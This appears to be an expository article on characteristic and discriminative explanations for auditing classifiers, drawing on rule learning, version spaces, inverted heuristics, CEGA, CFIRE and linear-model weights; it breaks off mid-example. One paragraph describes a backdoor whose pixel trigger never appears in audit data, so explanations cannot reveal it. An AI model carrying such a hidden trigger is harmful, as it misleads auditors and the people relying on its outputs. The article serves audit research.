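# Characteristic and discriminative explanations for auditing what a model has learned

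## What characteristic and discriminative explanations are

A characteristic explanation of a class lists the features that its members usually share. A discriminative explanation lists only the features that suffice to tell the class from other classes. The distinction goes back to early work in machine learning, when programs learned short, readable rules, and researchers now apply it to models that nobody can read directly. It matters when auditing what a model has learned from its training data, because the two kinds of explanation leave out different things.

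The typical model is a classifier, a program that assigns an input, such as an image or a text, to one of a fixed set of classes. The name of the class is the label. A feature is any property of the input that can vary, from the brightness of one pixel to the presence of a tumour. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) formally defines a classifier as a set of features, the space of all combinations of their values, a set of classes, and a function that maps every point of the space to a class. Training produces the function, which can be wrong. An explanation of a model that classifies X-rays therefore has to describe the X-rays that the model classifies as diseased (the model's class), whether or not a radiologist would agree.

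In an audit, someone inside or outside the company that built a model checks whether it does its job and does so for acceptable reasons. A common worry is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task, like a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. A miss is when the auditor fails to name a feature the model relies on, and a false alarm is when the auditor names one it does not rely on. Whether characteristic or discriminative explanations lead to fewer misses, and with how many false alarms, depends a good deal on what each contains.

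### The definitions of 1983

Thomas Dietterich and Ryszard Michalski defined the two terms in *A Comparative Review of Selected Methods for Learning from Examples* (1983). A characteristic description states facts that are true of all objects in a class. A discriminant description (the older word for "discriminative") states only the properties needed to tell a class from a fixed set of other classes, called the contrast class.

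They added that a characteristic description is an extreme case of a discriminant one, with unlimited contrast classes. For example, a trunk is enough to distinguish elephants from farm animals. If the comparison also includes tapirs, which have a short trunk, the description needs another property, such as tusks. Each added animal can make another property necessary. If the comparison includes every conceivable animal, even a grey tusked giant with a trunk and tiny ears, the description must include everything elephants have in common.

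A discriminative explanation is incomplete without its contrast class, because the correct explanation may change when the contrast class does, even if the model stays the same. A characteristic explanation does not depend on a contrast class, but it is longer and does not show which of its items distinguish the class from others.

Michalski and Kaufman (1997), in *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*, derived characteristic and discriminant descriptions from one table of 24 hard drives. A clustering program sorted the drives into three groups and described each group by everything its members had in common. This characteristic description had seven conditions for one group: no toll-free support, no five-year warranty, a certain radio-interference rating, an AC outlet, password protection, and two more about guarantees and loaned replacements. The discriminant description of the same group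 kept only the first two conditions. Both sets of rules classify all 24 drives identically.

The short and long rules can disagree about drives that nobody has seen yet. A drive with no toll-free support, no warranty and no password protection belongs to the group under the short rule and to no group under the long ones. Michalski and Kaufman note that discriminant descriptions generally cover much more of the space of possible cases than characteristic ones. An auditor who has checked a short rule against the available data has checked it on only a small part of what it covers.

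### Two directions of a rule and two measures

Later authors express the distinction by the direction of an if-then rule. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) uses elephants again. The discriminative rule runs from feature to class: if an animal has a trunk, it is an elephant. The characteristic rule runs from class to features: if an animal is an elephant, it is heavy, large and grey, with big ears, tusks and a trunk. (Michalski and Kaufman had written both kinds with the arrow pointing at the class, so the direction is a convention that came after the idea.)

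Each direction has its own measure. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, define the confidence of an ordinary rule as *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* counts the objects that meet the conditions and belong to the class, and *b* counts those that meet the conditions but belong elsewhere. This is an estimate of P(class | conditions), the probability of the class given the conditions. For a characteristic rule, as Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis (2024), in *Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules*, put it, confidence is the reverse, P(conditions | class):

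- discriminative: P(class | conditions) = P(conditions and class) / P(conditions)
- characteristic: P(conditions | class) = P(conditions and class) / P(class)

The two measures have the same numerator and differ only in the denominator. Nearly all elephants have four legs, so having four legs is highly characteristic of elephants, but it discriminates very badly because hardly any four-legged animals are elephants. Psychologists call mistaking one probability for the other the confusion of the inverse. Dietterich and Michalski asked for facts true of *all* members of a class, which means a characteristic confidence of 1. Facts about learned classes rarely hold for every member, so in practice one sets a somewhat lower threshold.

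A description can also be both characteristic and discriminative. *On Cognitive Preferences* gives the case of a "formal concept", a set of conditions that can't be extended without losing some of the examples it covers. The rule then holds in both directions. Together, the items in a long characteristic list will often separate the class well enough, but the list has more items than it needs to do so.

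The word "discriminative" has a different meaning in *discriminative classifier*, where it describes how a model was built. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) uses the term for a classifier trained to maximise the probability of the label given the input, whereas a generative classifier models how the inputs of each class come about. One can give a characteristic explanation of a discriminative classifier, and most characteristic explanations in the literature are of this kind.

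### An invented example

In this invented example, a model classifies 100 of 1,000 X-rays as diseased. For each image, the auditor has recorded whether it shows a lesion or carries a certain hospital's tag, and whether the patient is an adult. The table gives counts as well as proportions because people make fewer errors of judgement with frequencies than with percentages, according to psychology research reported by Kliegr and colleagues.

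| Feature | Among the 100 called diseased | Among the other 900 | P(feature), given diseased | P(diseased), given feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100/100 = 1.00 |
| Hospital tag | 95 | 5 | 0.95 | 95/100 = 0.95 |
| Adult | 98 | 602 | 0.98 | 98/700 = 0.14 |

The shortest discriminative rule that makes no mistakes includes only the lesion. The tag alone would put ten images in the wrong class, and it is redundant once the rule includes the lesion. A characteristic list with a threshold of 0.9 includes the lesion, the tag and the adult patient. A reader of this list at least learns that the tag is there, but also learns about adults, who make up 98% of the model's class mainly because they make up 70% of all the images.

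Some current ways of scoring explanations would give the longer list a lower score for this. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) defines a discriminative explanation as one that highlights the features that truly support the predicted class over all others. It grades an explanation by the share of its features that are pathognomonic, a medical term for a sign that is enough by itself to establish the diagnosis. On that scale, the lesion alone would count as perfectly discriminative. The list of all three features would count as weakly discriminative because only one of them is pathognomonic, even though only that list mentions the tag.

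### Association and reliance

Neither explanation shows whether the model relies on the tag. The table shows only association, a statistical dependence between a feature and an output, whereas a model relies on a feature if its output changes when that feature alone changes.

An example shows how far apart the two can be. Two models both produce the table above. The first calls an X-ray diseased exactly when it shows a lesion. The second calls it diseased when it shows a large lesion, or a small lesion and the tag. In these 1,000 images, the five lesions without a tag are all large, and 40 of the 95 tagged ones are small. The models therefore agree on every image, and neither the counts nor any rule learned from the counts can tell them apart. Fidelity, which measures how often an explanation used as a predictor agrees with the model, can't tell them apart either, because "lesion means diseased"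 correctly predicts both models' outputs on all 1,000 images.

Erasing the tag does distinguish the two models. If the auditor removes it from the 95 tagged images that the models called diseased, the first model's output changes on none of them and the second's changes on 40. The edit has to leave the rest of the image unchanged, because a model may react to a new feature, such as a grey patch where the tag was, instead of to the tag's absence.

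A different contrast class would also have helped. If the auditor collected 200 new X-rays, all with small lesions, and pasted the tag onto a random half, the tag-sensitive model would classify exactly that half as diseased. The shortest discriminative rule for the diseased class would then be the presence of the tag. In the original sample, the shortest rule left out the tag only because the lesion separated the classes equally well.

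A strong association cannot replace such a test. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding spurious shortcuts in text classifiers, screens candidate features by building a two-by-two table for each pair of feature and label in the training data. It then applies Fisher's exact test, with a correction for the number of tests, and keeps the pairs whose odds ratio is high enough. In the invented example, the odds ratio between the tag and the model's output is 3,401, against about 24 for adulthood. The tag would easily pass any such screen for both models, including the one that ignores it. Screening gives an auditor candidates, which is why the subtitle of *UNMASK* mentions both discovering shortcuts and causally verifying them.

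### Families of explanation and where they fall

Few methods for explaining models are labelled "characteristic" or "discriminative", so classifying them takes some judgement. Explanations across the field are also either local, covering a single prediction, or global, covering the model's behaviour on a class or a whole dataset. Characteristic explanations are global almost by definition, because a feature can only be "usually shared" among several inputs.

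Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its importance to an output. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, weights them by their closeness to the original, and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on them. SHAP uses a method from game theory to score each feature by its marginal contribution to the output. For images, researchers often use gradients. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a saliency map as the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel, so bright spots mark pixels where a small change would affect the score most. Grad-CAM averages the gradients for each channel of a layer inside the network, uses the averages as weights in a sum of the channels, and keeps the positive part as a coarse heatmap.

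Attributions are arguably closer to discriminative explanations, since they measure what changes the output rather than what members of the class share. But there are two objections to classifying them this way. First, attributions score every feature, so the full list is as long as any characteristic explanation and is short only if someone keeps just the top few. Second, the gradient of a single class score doesn't explicitly compare that class with another, so a pixel can raise the scores for both "beagle" and "basset hound". Attributions can also give high scores to suppressor variables, which are features unrelated to the label that a model uses to cancel noise in other features.

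Rules such as anchors are the clearest discriminative explanations. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) look for a condition that is sufficient for one prediction, meaning that changes to the rest of the input should rarely change the prediction while the condition holds. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the words "not" and "bad" are an anchor if at least 95% of altered sentences that keep both words still get the prediction "positive". The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time until the rule is precise enough, so it favours short rules and leaves out conditions it did not need. Because the method queries the model on altered inputs, it gives better evidence of what the model relies on than a table of counts does, but that evidence depends on the alterations. For images, the method pastes other pictures over everything outside the anchor,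 and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that the results are quite unrealistic.

Alkhatib and colleagues turn such local explanations into characteristic ones. Their method, CEGA, collects the features that LIME, SHAP or Anchors identified as important across many predictions, mines them for regularities, and keeps the rules that run from a class to a set of conditions. Keeping the rules that run from conditions to a class instead gives discriminative rules. CEGA's rules are characteristic in form, but they can include only features that the local method has already identified as important. They therefore describe what the explanations of a class have in common, which may be less than what its members have in common.

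A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to an input that would have changed the prediction. For example, without this lesion, the model would have called the X-ray healthy. The explanation is discriminative, with an explicit contrast class, and it directly shows that the model relies on a feature, provided that only that feature is changed. It usually gives only one change even when several would change the prediction, so an auditor who sees that removing the lesion changes the prediction may never find out that removing the tag would too.

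Concept activation vectors start from a concept that the auditor chooses, such as stripes. The auditor gathers images with and without stripes and fits a linear boundary between the activations they produce inside the network. The direction across that boundary represents the concept. The auditor then measures the proportion of images in a class, such as zebras, for which a small step in that direction would raise the class score. The result is a proportion over a class, like a characteristic measure, but it measures the sensitivity of the class score, like an attribution, so it could be classed as either. A larger limit in practice is that someone has to think of the concept first.

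Typical examples are real inputs that represent a class. They seem to be the purest characteristic explanation, since an example shows everything at once, including the tag, and leaves the viewer to notice it. However, the way they are selected can make them more discriminative. Michalski and Kaufman mention a "method of outstanding representatives" that picks the examples most different from the others, which is closer to discrimination than the name suggests.

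It is harder to say whether a synthesised image is characteristic or discriminative. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) starts from a blank image and adjusts it to maximise the score of a class, minus a penalty that keeps the pixel values small. It uses the raw score instead of the network's final probability, because lowering the scores of other classes is enough to raise that probability. This makes the image more characteristic. But the network learned its raw scores by being trained to tell classes apart, so the image may still exaggerate features that distinguish the class and omit features that are merely common in it. *UNBOX* (2026) generates images that a classifier accepts with high confidence, collects words that describe them, and treats the result as evidence of which features are discriminative for the model. For the class "daisy", the evidence pointed to background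 vegetation more than to the shape of the flower.

### How a feature comes to be hidden

The features that auditors look for escape notice for different reasons, and the reason affects which explanation has a chance.

Many spurious features are accidents of the data. *DDB* (2025) gives the example of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs on which researchers train classifiers to recognise blond hair. Most of the blond people in it are women with long hair, so a classifier learns to rely on gender and hair length, which predict the label but don't determine it. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* explains that once a model in training uses the easy feature to fit most examples confidently, those examples leave little error to push it towards the feature that matters. Anyone who thinks to check can find such an association by counting how often the feature and the label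 occur together in the data.

Redundancy can hide a feature from an explanation. In the invented example, the tag is frequent and visible, but the short rule omits it because the lesion already distinguishes the class. Redundancy can also mislead a careless test of whether a model relies on a feature. Suppose another model calls an X-ray diseased if it shows a lesion *or* a tag. Erasing the tag from an image that has both doesn't change the output. The tag makes a difference only in images without a lesion, so an auditor who edits only typical members of the class will wrongly conclude that the model doesn't rely on the tag.

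Someone with access to the training can also deliberately hide a behavior by teaching the model to respond to a trigger, such as a particular pattern of pixels, that never occurs in ordinary X-rays. The trigger's count in the auditor's 1,000 images is then zero in both columns. It is not characteristic of either class, and P(diseased | trigger) is zero divided by zero, so no rule of any length learned from those images can contain it. Yet the model relies on the trigger completely whenever it appears. To find it, the auditor needs inputs that contain it or a way to look inside the model.

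## Evidence from rule learning: which features a short description drops

Rule learning is the branch of machine learning that produces readable if-then rules. Often several features each separate a class perfectly in the available data, and a program searching for a short rule has to pick one. Rule-learning researchers have worked out in some detail how programs choose and what happens to the features they leave out.

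### All the rules that fit

In *Version Spaces*, Mitchell (1977) proposed keeping every rule that fits the data, and discussed this approach in the context of Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules of chemical spectroscopy. The version space is the set of all candidate rules that agree with every labelled example. This set can be huge, so the method stores only its two boundaries, from which the other rules can be recovered. The general boundary contains the broadest rules that exclude every negative example (an example outside the class). The specific boundary contains the narrowest rules that include every positive example. In slides for the textbook *Machine Learning*, Mitchell defines the version space as every rule *h* for which *g* ≥ *h* ≥ *s*, where *g* is some rule in the general boundary, *s* is some rule in the specific boundary, and ≥ means "at least as general as".

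Broad rules have few conditions and narrow rules have many. The general boundary therefore holds the short discriminative descriptions of a class, and the specific boundary holds the characteristic description. (Logicians have stricter counterparts of the two, called implicants and implicates.)

Candidate elimination updates the boundaries and is easy to run by hand. Suppose each X-ray has three yes/no features in the order lesion, tag, adult, so that (1,1,0) is an image of a child with a lesion and a hospital tag. A rule gives each feature either a required value or a question mark, which allows any value. The positives are the images the model classifies as diseased.

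| Image | Model's output | Specific boundary | General boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | covers nothing | (?,?,?) |
| (1,1,1) | diseased | (1,1,1) | (?,?,?) |
| (1,1,0) | diseased | (1,1,?) | (?,?,?) |
| (0,0,1) | healthy | (1,1,?) | (1,?,?) and (?,1,?) |
| (0,0,0) | healthy | (1,1,?) | (1,?,?) and (?,1,?) |

The narrowest rule that covers the first positive is a copy of it. The second positive is from a child, so the last 1 in the rule becomes a question mark. The first negative, (0,0,1), eliminates the rule that covers everything. Adding one condition to that rule could exclude this image by requiring a lesion, a tag, or a patient who is not an adult. The age condition would also exclude the positive (1,1,1), so only "lesion" and "tag" remain. The last negative changes nothing because both rules already exclude it.

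After four images, the version space contains three rules: "lesion", "tag", and "lesion and tag". The characteristic description includes the tag. The discriminative description can be either "lesion" or "tag", which are equally short, so a program that reports one of them at random has an even chance of leaving the tag out.

Suppose a fifth image, (0,1,1), has the tag but no lesion, and the model classifies it as healthy. This eliminates the rule "tag". The general boundary shrinks to "lesion", while the specific boundary stays at "lesion and tag". The shortest description no longer mentions the tag, but the model may still require it, because "lesion and tag" still fits all five images. If the fifth image had been a negative with a lesion and no tag, the shortest description would have been "tag" alone. So the feature that a short description names depends on which negatives the auditor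 has. The characteristic description depends only on the positives and is the same in all these cases. It doesn't prove that the model relies on the tag, either, since the tag stays in the description until a positive without a tag is added.

Unlike a program learning from fixed data, an auditor can also make a new image and run the model on it. The three rules that fit the first four images disagree only about images with a lesion or a tag but not both. Two such images, one with only a tag and one with only a lesion, are enough to decide between them. If the model classifies just one of the two as diseased, the feature in that image is the rule. If it classifies both as healthy, the rule is "lesion and tag". If it classifies both as diseased, the version space is empty, so no single combination of required features describes the model. In that case, either feature alone may be enough for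 a diseased classification.

The number of rules that fit grows quickly with redundancy. If *k* features all occur in every positive and none occurs in any negative, any non-empty selection of them is a rule that fits, so there are 2^*k* − 1 such rules. Ten features give 1,023 rules, only one of which names all ten. *PREF-XAI* (2026), which proposes choosing rule explanations to suit a user's preferences, describes a similar rapid growth in the number of possible explanations of trained models. When features are strongly correlated, many different sets of conditions describe the same region of inputs.

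### Why rule learners stop early

Version spaces are rarely practical, since a single mislabelled example can leave no rule that fits. Most programs instead build a small set of rules, usually by a procedure called covering, which Huynh, Fürnkranz and Beck (2023) describe in *Efficient learning of large sets of locally optimal classification rules*. The program finds one good rule, removes the examples that rule covers, and repeats until it has covered every example or met another stopping criterion. AQ, the ancestor of these programs, picked a random example and looked for the best rule that covered it. CN2 and the still widely used Ripper look for the rule that does best over all the remaining examples, and Ripper then prunes its rules further. Huynh and colleagues point out that a rule found this way may not be the best one for any of the examples it covers.

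Removing examples can also hide a redundant feature permanently. In the invented data on 1,000 X-rays, the rule "lesion means diseased" covers all 100 images that the model calls diseased. Once the program removes them, none are left from which to learn about the tag. LORD, a program by Huynh and colleagues, removes no examples and searches for the best rule for each one. It was more accurate on average than leading rule learners, but it produces far more rules, and they concede that the whole set is hard to understand.

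The way programs score rules matters even more. The score is a formula *h*(*p*, *n*), called a coverage heuristic, where *p* is the number of positives the rule covers and *n* the number of negatives. The program starts with no conditions, adds whichever condition improves the score most, and stops when nothing improves it. This leads to short rules because, as Beck, Fürnkranz and Huynh (2024) explain in *When Characteristic Rule-based Models Should be Preferred over Discriminative Ones*, a condition that changes neither *p* nor *n* can't change the score, so the program doesn't add it, even if it is true of the class.

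A tiny dataset of countries illustrates this. Any one of three conditions separates Austria, Czechia and Slovakia from Bolivia, Brazil and Ecuador: an area below 184,000 square kilometres, a median age of at least 36.7 years, or yearly emissions of at least 4.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person. A conventional program learns only one of these conditions, say area, and places countries that meet it in Europe and all others in South America. Of four new countries, the area rule wrongly places Germany in South America and Uruguay in Europe. The age rule would have misclassified Kosovo, and the emissions rule would have misclassified Albania.

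Beck and colleagues then combine all three conditions into one rule for Europe and the three opposite conditions into one rule for South America. None of the new countries fully satisfies either rule, so Beck and colleagues assign each one to the continent whose rule it comes closer to satisfying. Germany, Albania and Kosovo each meet two of the three European conditions, and Uruguay meets two of the South American ones, so this method classifies all four correctly.

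Ten hand-picked countries are weak evidence about accuracy in general, but they do show that the score cannot detect the difference. On the training data, the area rule and the three-condition rule for Europe both cover three positives and no negatives, so no formula based on *p* and *n* can rank the longer one higher.

Thresholds can also score the same when one describes far more of Europe than the other. Suppose the program learns from all ten countries and has reached the rule "Europe if the area is at least 316,000 square kilometres", which covers Germany but also Bolivia and Brazil. Adding either "median age at least 36.3" or "median age at least 44.5" excludes the two South American countries. The scores are equal, although the lower threshold is also true of four more European countries and the higher one is nearly a description of Germany. *Beyond Discriminant Patterns* more broadly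 criticizes rule methods that look for discriminative patterns, because they often ignore whether the rules will hold up when the data in use differ from the training data.

### Inverted heuristics

One remedy is to change the formula. Stecher, Janssen and Fürnkranz (2014), in *Separating Rule Refinement and Rule Selection Heuristics in Inductive Rule Learning*, introduced inverted heuristics, which favour conditions that keep the positives over conditions that quickly exclude the negatives. For a common formula named after Laplace, with *P* positives and *N* negatives in total, the two versions are:

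- regular: (*p* + 1) / (*p* + *n* + 2)
- inverted: (*N* − *n* + 1) / (*N* − *n* + *P* − *p* + 2)

The regular version is roughly the share of positives among the examples the rule covers, and the inverted version is roughly the share of negatives among the examples it leaves out.

The choice can decide which feature comes first. Suppose the auditor of the 1,000 X-rays has recorded only large lesions, which appear in 60 of the 100 images called diseased and in none of the others. The tag's counts are still 95 and 5. The regular formula gives 0.98 to the large lesion and 0.94 to the tag, so the rule starts with the lesion. The inverted formula gives 0.96 to the large lesion and 0.99 to the tag, so the rule starts with the tag. (The regular program would also get to the tag, but only in a second rule for the 40 diseased images that its first rule misses.)

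If the auditor has recorded all lesions, though, the learner picks the lesion first under either formula and then stops, because adding the tag would lose five positives and exclude no negatives. An inverted heuristic therefore doesn't bring back a tag made redundant by a feature that separates the classes perfectly.

Rules learned with an inverted heuristic tend to be longer, but a longer rule is not necessarily a complete one. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* gives two lists of rules for identifying poisonous mushrooms, one learned with the Laplace formula and the other with its inverted version, from a standard dataset of 8,124 mushrooms. Both lists cover all 3,916 poisonous mushrooms without a mistake. The regular list has 11 rules, nine of them with a single condition, and its first rule is that a mushroom with a foul smell is poisonous. The inverted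 list has seven rules with up to seven conditions each. Its first rule requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring, and a silky stalk above the ring.

The long rules read more like a description of a mushroom, and researchers have used crowdsourcing to test whether people find such rules more plausible. But none of the seven includes smell. In the short list, three smells (foul, pungent and creosote) alone account for 2,608 of the poisonous mushrooms. If the seven long rules explained a classifier that relied on smell, an auditor would miss that reliance. Smell is probably absent because no single smell covers enough of the poisonous mushrooms to score well at the start. Four of the seven rules do include a white veil, which nearly every mushroom in the dataset has, edible or not.

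Beck and colleagues also show that an inverted heuristic does not always produce long rules. Their counterexample uses all the countries except Brazil. The condition of a median age of at least 29.1 years covers all six European countries and, by mistake, Uruguay. Any further condition that excludes Uruguay also excludes at least one European country, so the inverted heuristic stops at a single condition. A regular heuristic typically adds a further condition despite that loss, and so produces the longer rule.

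*Refinement and Selection Heuristics* (2017) reports that inverted heuristics produce rules with better coverage, and that its rule-learning algorithms are about as accurate as the best existing ones. Better coverage is useful, but the mushroom rules suggest that an auditor shouldn't treat the output as a list of everything typical of a class.

A simpler fix is to keep the short rule and list the redundant features next to it. *On Cognitive Preferences* describes these "supporting factors", which Gamberger and Lavrač proposed in 2003. They are features that are absent from the rule but whose distributions differ greatly between the classes. Medical experts found rules more plausible with these factors attached. In the X-ray example, the tag would be on the list, with adulthood ranked far below it, which seems to be roughly what an auditor would want.

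### What the extra conditions add

Beck and colleagues' own program combines conditions with "and" and "or". They changed how it breaks ties to get longer rules reliably. When two expressions have the same score, the discriminative version selects the smaller one, while the characteristic version selects the larger one. The characteristic version also always adds conditions until it has 20. They compared the two versions on five public datasets, choosing ones in which the short models ignore most of the features, so that the long models could differ from them.

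With complete data, neither version was clearly better. The short models led by 3.5 percentage points on labour contracts and by 3 points on zoo animals, but these datasets are so small that the differences amount to two contracts and three animals. On the other three datasets, the versions differed by no more than a quarter of a point.

They then deleted 30% of the values in the test data, leaving the training data complete. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Strict evaluation requires the logical expression for a class to hold, while graded evaluation gives partial credit for the conditions that hold.

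| Dataset | Short, strict | Long, strict | Short, graded | Long, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour contracts | 79.0 | 80.7 | 64.9 | 64.9 |
| Mushrooms | 84.0 | 88.0 | 79.6 | 75.5 |
| Soybean diseases | 19.8 | 46.7 | 52.9 | 57.3 |
| Votes | 78.4 | 78.2 | 87.1 | 87.1 |
| Zoo animals | 41.6 | 65.4 | 62.4 | 85.2 |

The long models did much better on soybeans and zoo animals, with little or no consistent difference on the rest. When values were missing from the training data as well, the two versions scored within two points of each other on every dataset.

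In the zoo data, the short model recognises a mammal only by its milk, so it has no other feature to use when that value is missing. The long model is more robust because it also requires that the animal breathes, has no feathers, and either lays no eggs or has hair, among other things. But 12 of its 20 conditions form a clause that is true of every animal, because it accepts both predators and non-predators. Beck and colleagues conclude that characteristic models need pruning too.

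An auditor can take the soybean and zoo results as evidence that the features a short rule drops can carry a lot of information about the class. A neural network trained on the same data could well use those features, but these experiments don't test whether it does, because the rules are the classifier here.

### CEGA and rules about another model

Alkhatib and colleagues did use rules to explain a separate model. The core of CEGA, their method for turning explanations of single predictions into characteristic rules, has four steps:

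1. Run a local explainer, such as LIME, SHAP or Anchors, on the model's prediction for each input in a sample.
2. Turn each explanation into a set of items. For an anchor, these are its conditions and the predicted class. For LIME or SHAP, they are the features whose scores pass a threshold, grouped with the class they support.
3. Search these sets with Apriori, a standard algorithm for finding items that often occur together, and form if-then rules that are frequent and reliable enough.
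4. Keep only the rules that run from a class to conditions. If two rules for a class overlap so that one has a subset of the other's conditions, and the shorter one has higher confidence, drop the longer one.

As a side effect, the fourth step of CEGA will drop most rules with several conditions, because adding a condition can never raise P(conditions | class) and usually lowers it. The top 11 characteristic rules that Alkhatib and colleagues print for a dataset of German loan applicants have one condition each, while the top 11 discriminative rules have two each. The characteristic description of a class is therefore its whole list of rules rather than any single rule.

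They tested CEGA on 20 public datasets, each with two classes, against Anchors and against GLocalX, which merges local rules into fewer general ones. The models to explain were ensembles of decision trees. To measure fidelity, they used a naive Bayes classifier to turn each set of rules into predictions and compared these with the model's outputs on fresh data. One of their measures is AUC, the probability that the rules rank a random input from one predicted class above a random input from the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Here are four of the datasets:

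| Dataset | Anchors | GLocalX | CEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census data) | 0.93 with 378 rules | 0.87 with 23 rules | 0.91 with 7 rules |
| German Credit | 0.75 with 39 rules | 0.59 with 25 rules | 0.79 with 6 rules |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.87 with 842 rules | 0.33 with 158 rules | 0.77 with 4 rules |
| Spambase (email) | 0.98 with 193 rules | 0.50 with 4 rules | 0.97 with 8 rules |

Across all 20, CEGA and Anchors had significantly higher fidelity than GLocalX and did not differ significantly from each other. Anchors needed significantly more rules than the other two, which is unsurprising because it produces a rule for each prediction rather than a summary of a dataset.

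Alkhatib and colleagues ran a fairer test of the characteristic form in an ablation that reversed the direction of the rules and kept the rest of CEGA. With SHAP as the local explainer, describing the Adult model took 7 characteristic rules with an AUC of 0.90, or 177 discriminative rules with an AUC of 0.79. The characteristic rules had the higher AUC on 13 datasets and the discriminative rules on 4, with 3 ties, and the difference was statistically significant. However, the researchers tuned the confidence threshold for the characteristic rules to get high fidelity, but fixed it at 100% for the discriminative rules to keep their number manageable. Some of the gap may come from this tuning.

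The rules for German Credit are more interesting to an auditor than the averages. One of the 11 top characteristic rules links the output "good" to single male applicants, with a confidence of 0.993. Another links "good" to a credit history described as critical. Many auditors would want to investigate both. Neither feature appears in the 11 top discriminative rules, although one or both could appear further down the list of 110. Nobody tested whether changing an applicant's sex or marital status would change the model's output.

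The confidence figures also need careful reading, because CEGA bases them on counts of items in explanations, not of applicants. In the same list, the class "bad" implies that the loan is for education (0.993) and that it is for a new car (0.987). A loan in this dataset has only one purpose, so these can't be the proportions of bad applicants with each purpose. For yes/no features, CEGA also counts a feature in favour of one class when its absence was evidence for the other. The figure for new cars is therefore closer to how consistently SHAP counts a new car against the applicant. That is arguably more useful in an audit than a proportion, since it concerns the model's behaviour, but it isn't a characteristic description in the 1983 sense. CEGA also works only with features that the local explainer has picked out, so its rules omit the tag whenever Anchors leaves it out as unnecessary.

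### Closed itemsets and the limits of fidelity

*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) also starts from local explanations but gets longer rules in a different way. It looks only for *closed* itemsets, which are sets that would occur less often if any item were added. These correspond to the formal concepts of formal concept analysis, a mathematical theory that pairs each set of objects with all the properties they share.

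Their worked example has six sets of letters: bce, abde, abde, abce, abcde and bcd. The combination bde occurs in three of them. All three also contain *a*, so bde is not closed, but abde is. An algorithm that looks for short combinations may report bde and omit *a* as redundant, whereas one that looks for closed combinations has to include it. Of the 19 combinations that occur in at least half of the sets, only 7 are closed. These 7 retain the information in all 19 and leave less to search. If every image with a lesion also had a tag, the closed version of "lesion" would be "lesion and tag". In CFIRE, though, the items are features that the local explainer marks as important, so the tag could be included only if the explainer marked it. CFIRE's last step then picks a small number of rules that together cover the class, which can drop features again.

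Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 14 datasets, with 50 neural networks for each. On the seven datasets with two classes, they also ran CEGA. For each network, they used the most accurate of 54 CEGA rule sets, which included rules in both directions. CEGA's average F1 score, which measures fidelity by combining precision and coverage, ranged from 0.09 to 0.57, while CFIRE's ranged from 0.75 to 0.96. Müller and colleagues attribute CEGA's low scores to its code, which limits each rule to three features and so makes the rules too general.

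This is hard to reconcile with the original results. Alkhatib and colleagues reported an F1 score of about 0.9 for CEGA on Spambase, while Müller and colleagues found 0.29 on the same dataset. The gap may be partly due to the models, since the earlier study used tree ensembles rather than networks. The naive Bayes step may also matter, because it can predict well from a few crude rules by weighting them. If so, part of CEGA's fidelity comes from weights that a reader of the rules doesn't see.

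These studies measured accuracy, fidelity and the number of rules. None planted a flaw in a model and checked whether the rules revealed it. The measures they used can settle little about what a model relies on. For example, Müller and colleagues ran CFIRE twice on the same network, which predicts whether someone donated blood. With explanations from LIME, the rules used the amount of blood a person had given and how recently. With explanations from Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, the rules also used the time since the person's first donation, and recency moved from the rule for donors to the rule for non-donors. The F1 scores were nearly the same, at 0.899 and 0.895.

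## Evidence from linear models: weights and patterns

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses a class according to whether the total exceeds a threshold. If one feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same, the total changes by that feature's weight, so the model relies only on features with non-zero weights. Because we know what the model relies on, we can calculate where each kind of explanation goes wrong, which we could not do with the fidelity scores from rule learning.

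### Two vectors for one model

A linear model's output is *f*(x) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*. The weights are a discriminative explanation. Training fits them jointly to separate the classes, so one feature's weight depends on which other features are in the model, much as a rule learner's next condition depends on the conditions already in the rule.

The characteristic counterpart is the activation pattern, which Stefan Haufe and others proposed in 2014 for brain-imaging data. It gives each feature its covariance with the model's output. (Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, negative when one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero when they have no linear relationship.) Since the output is itself a weighted sum, the pattern follows from the weights:

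Cov(*x*ⱼ, *f*) = Cov(*x*ⱼ, *x*₁)*w*₁ + … + Cov(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₙ)*w*ₙ

The constant *b* drops out. The pattern for all features at once is **a** = Σ**w**, the weights multiplied by the covariance matrix Σ. This matrix contains the covariance between every pair of features.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) calls the weights a backward model, from the features to the label, and the pattern a forward model, from the output back to the features. These are the same two directions as in a rule. Each entry of the pattern describes one feature's relationship with the output, so a feature keeps its score even if another feature makes it redundant.

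### A feature that predicts nothing

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-feature example in which weights and pattern disagree completely. The feature *x*₁ could be the brightness of a patch of lung on an X-ray, and *x*₂ the brightness of an empty corner of the same film. The label *y* is +1 for diseased and −1 for healthy, with equal probability. *x*₁ is the label plus noise, while *x*₂ is only noise. Much of that noise is also in *x*₁, because a longer exposure affects the whole film.

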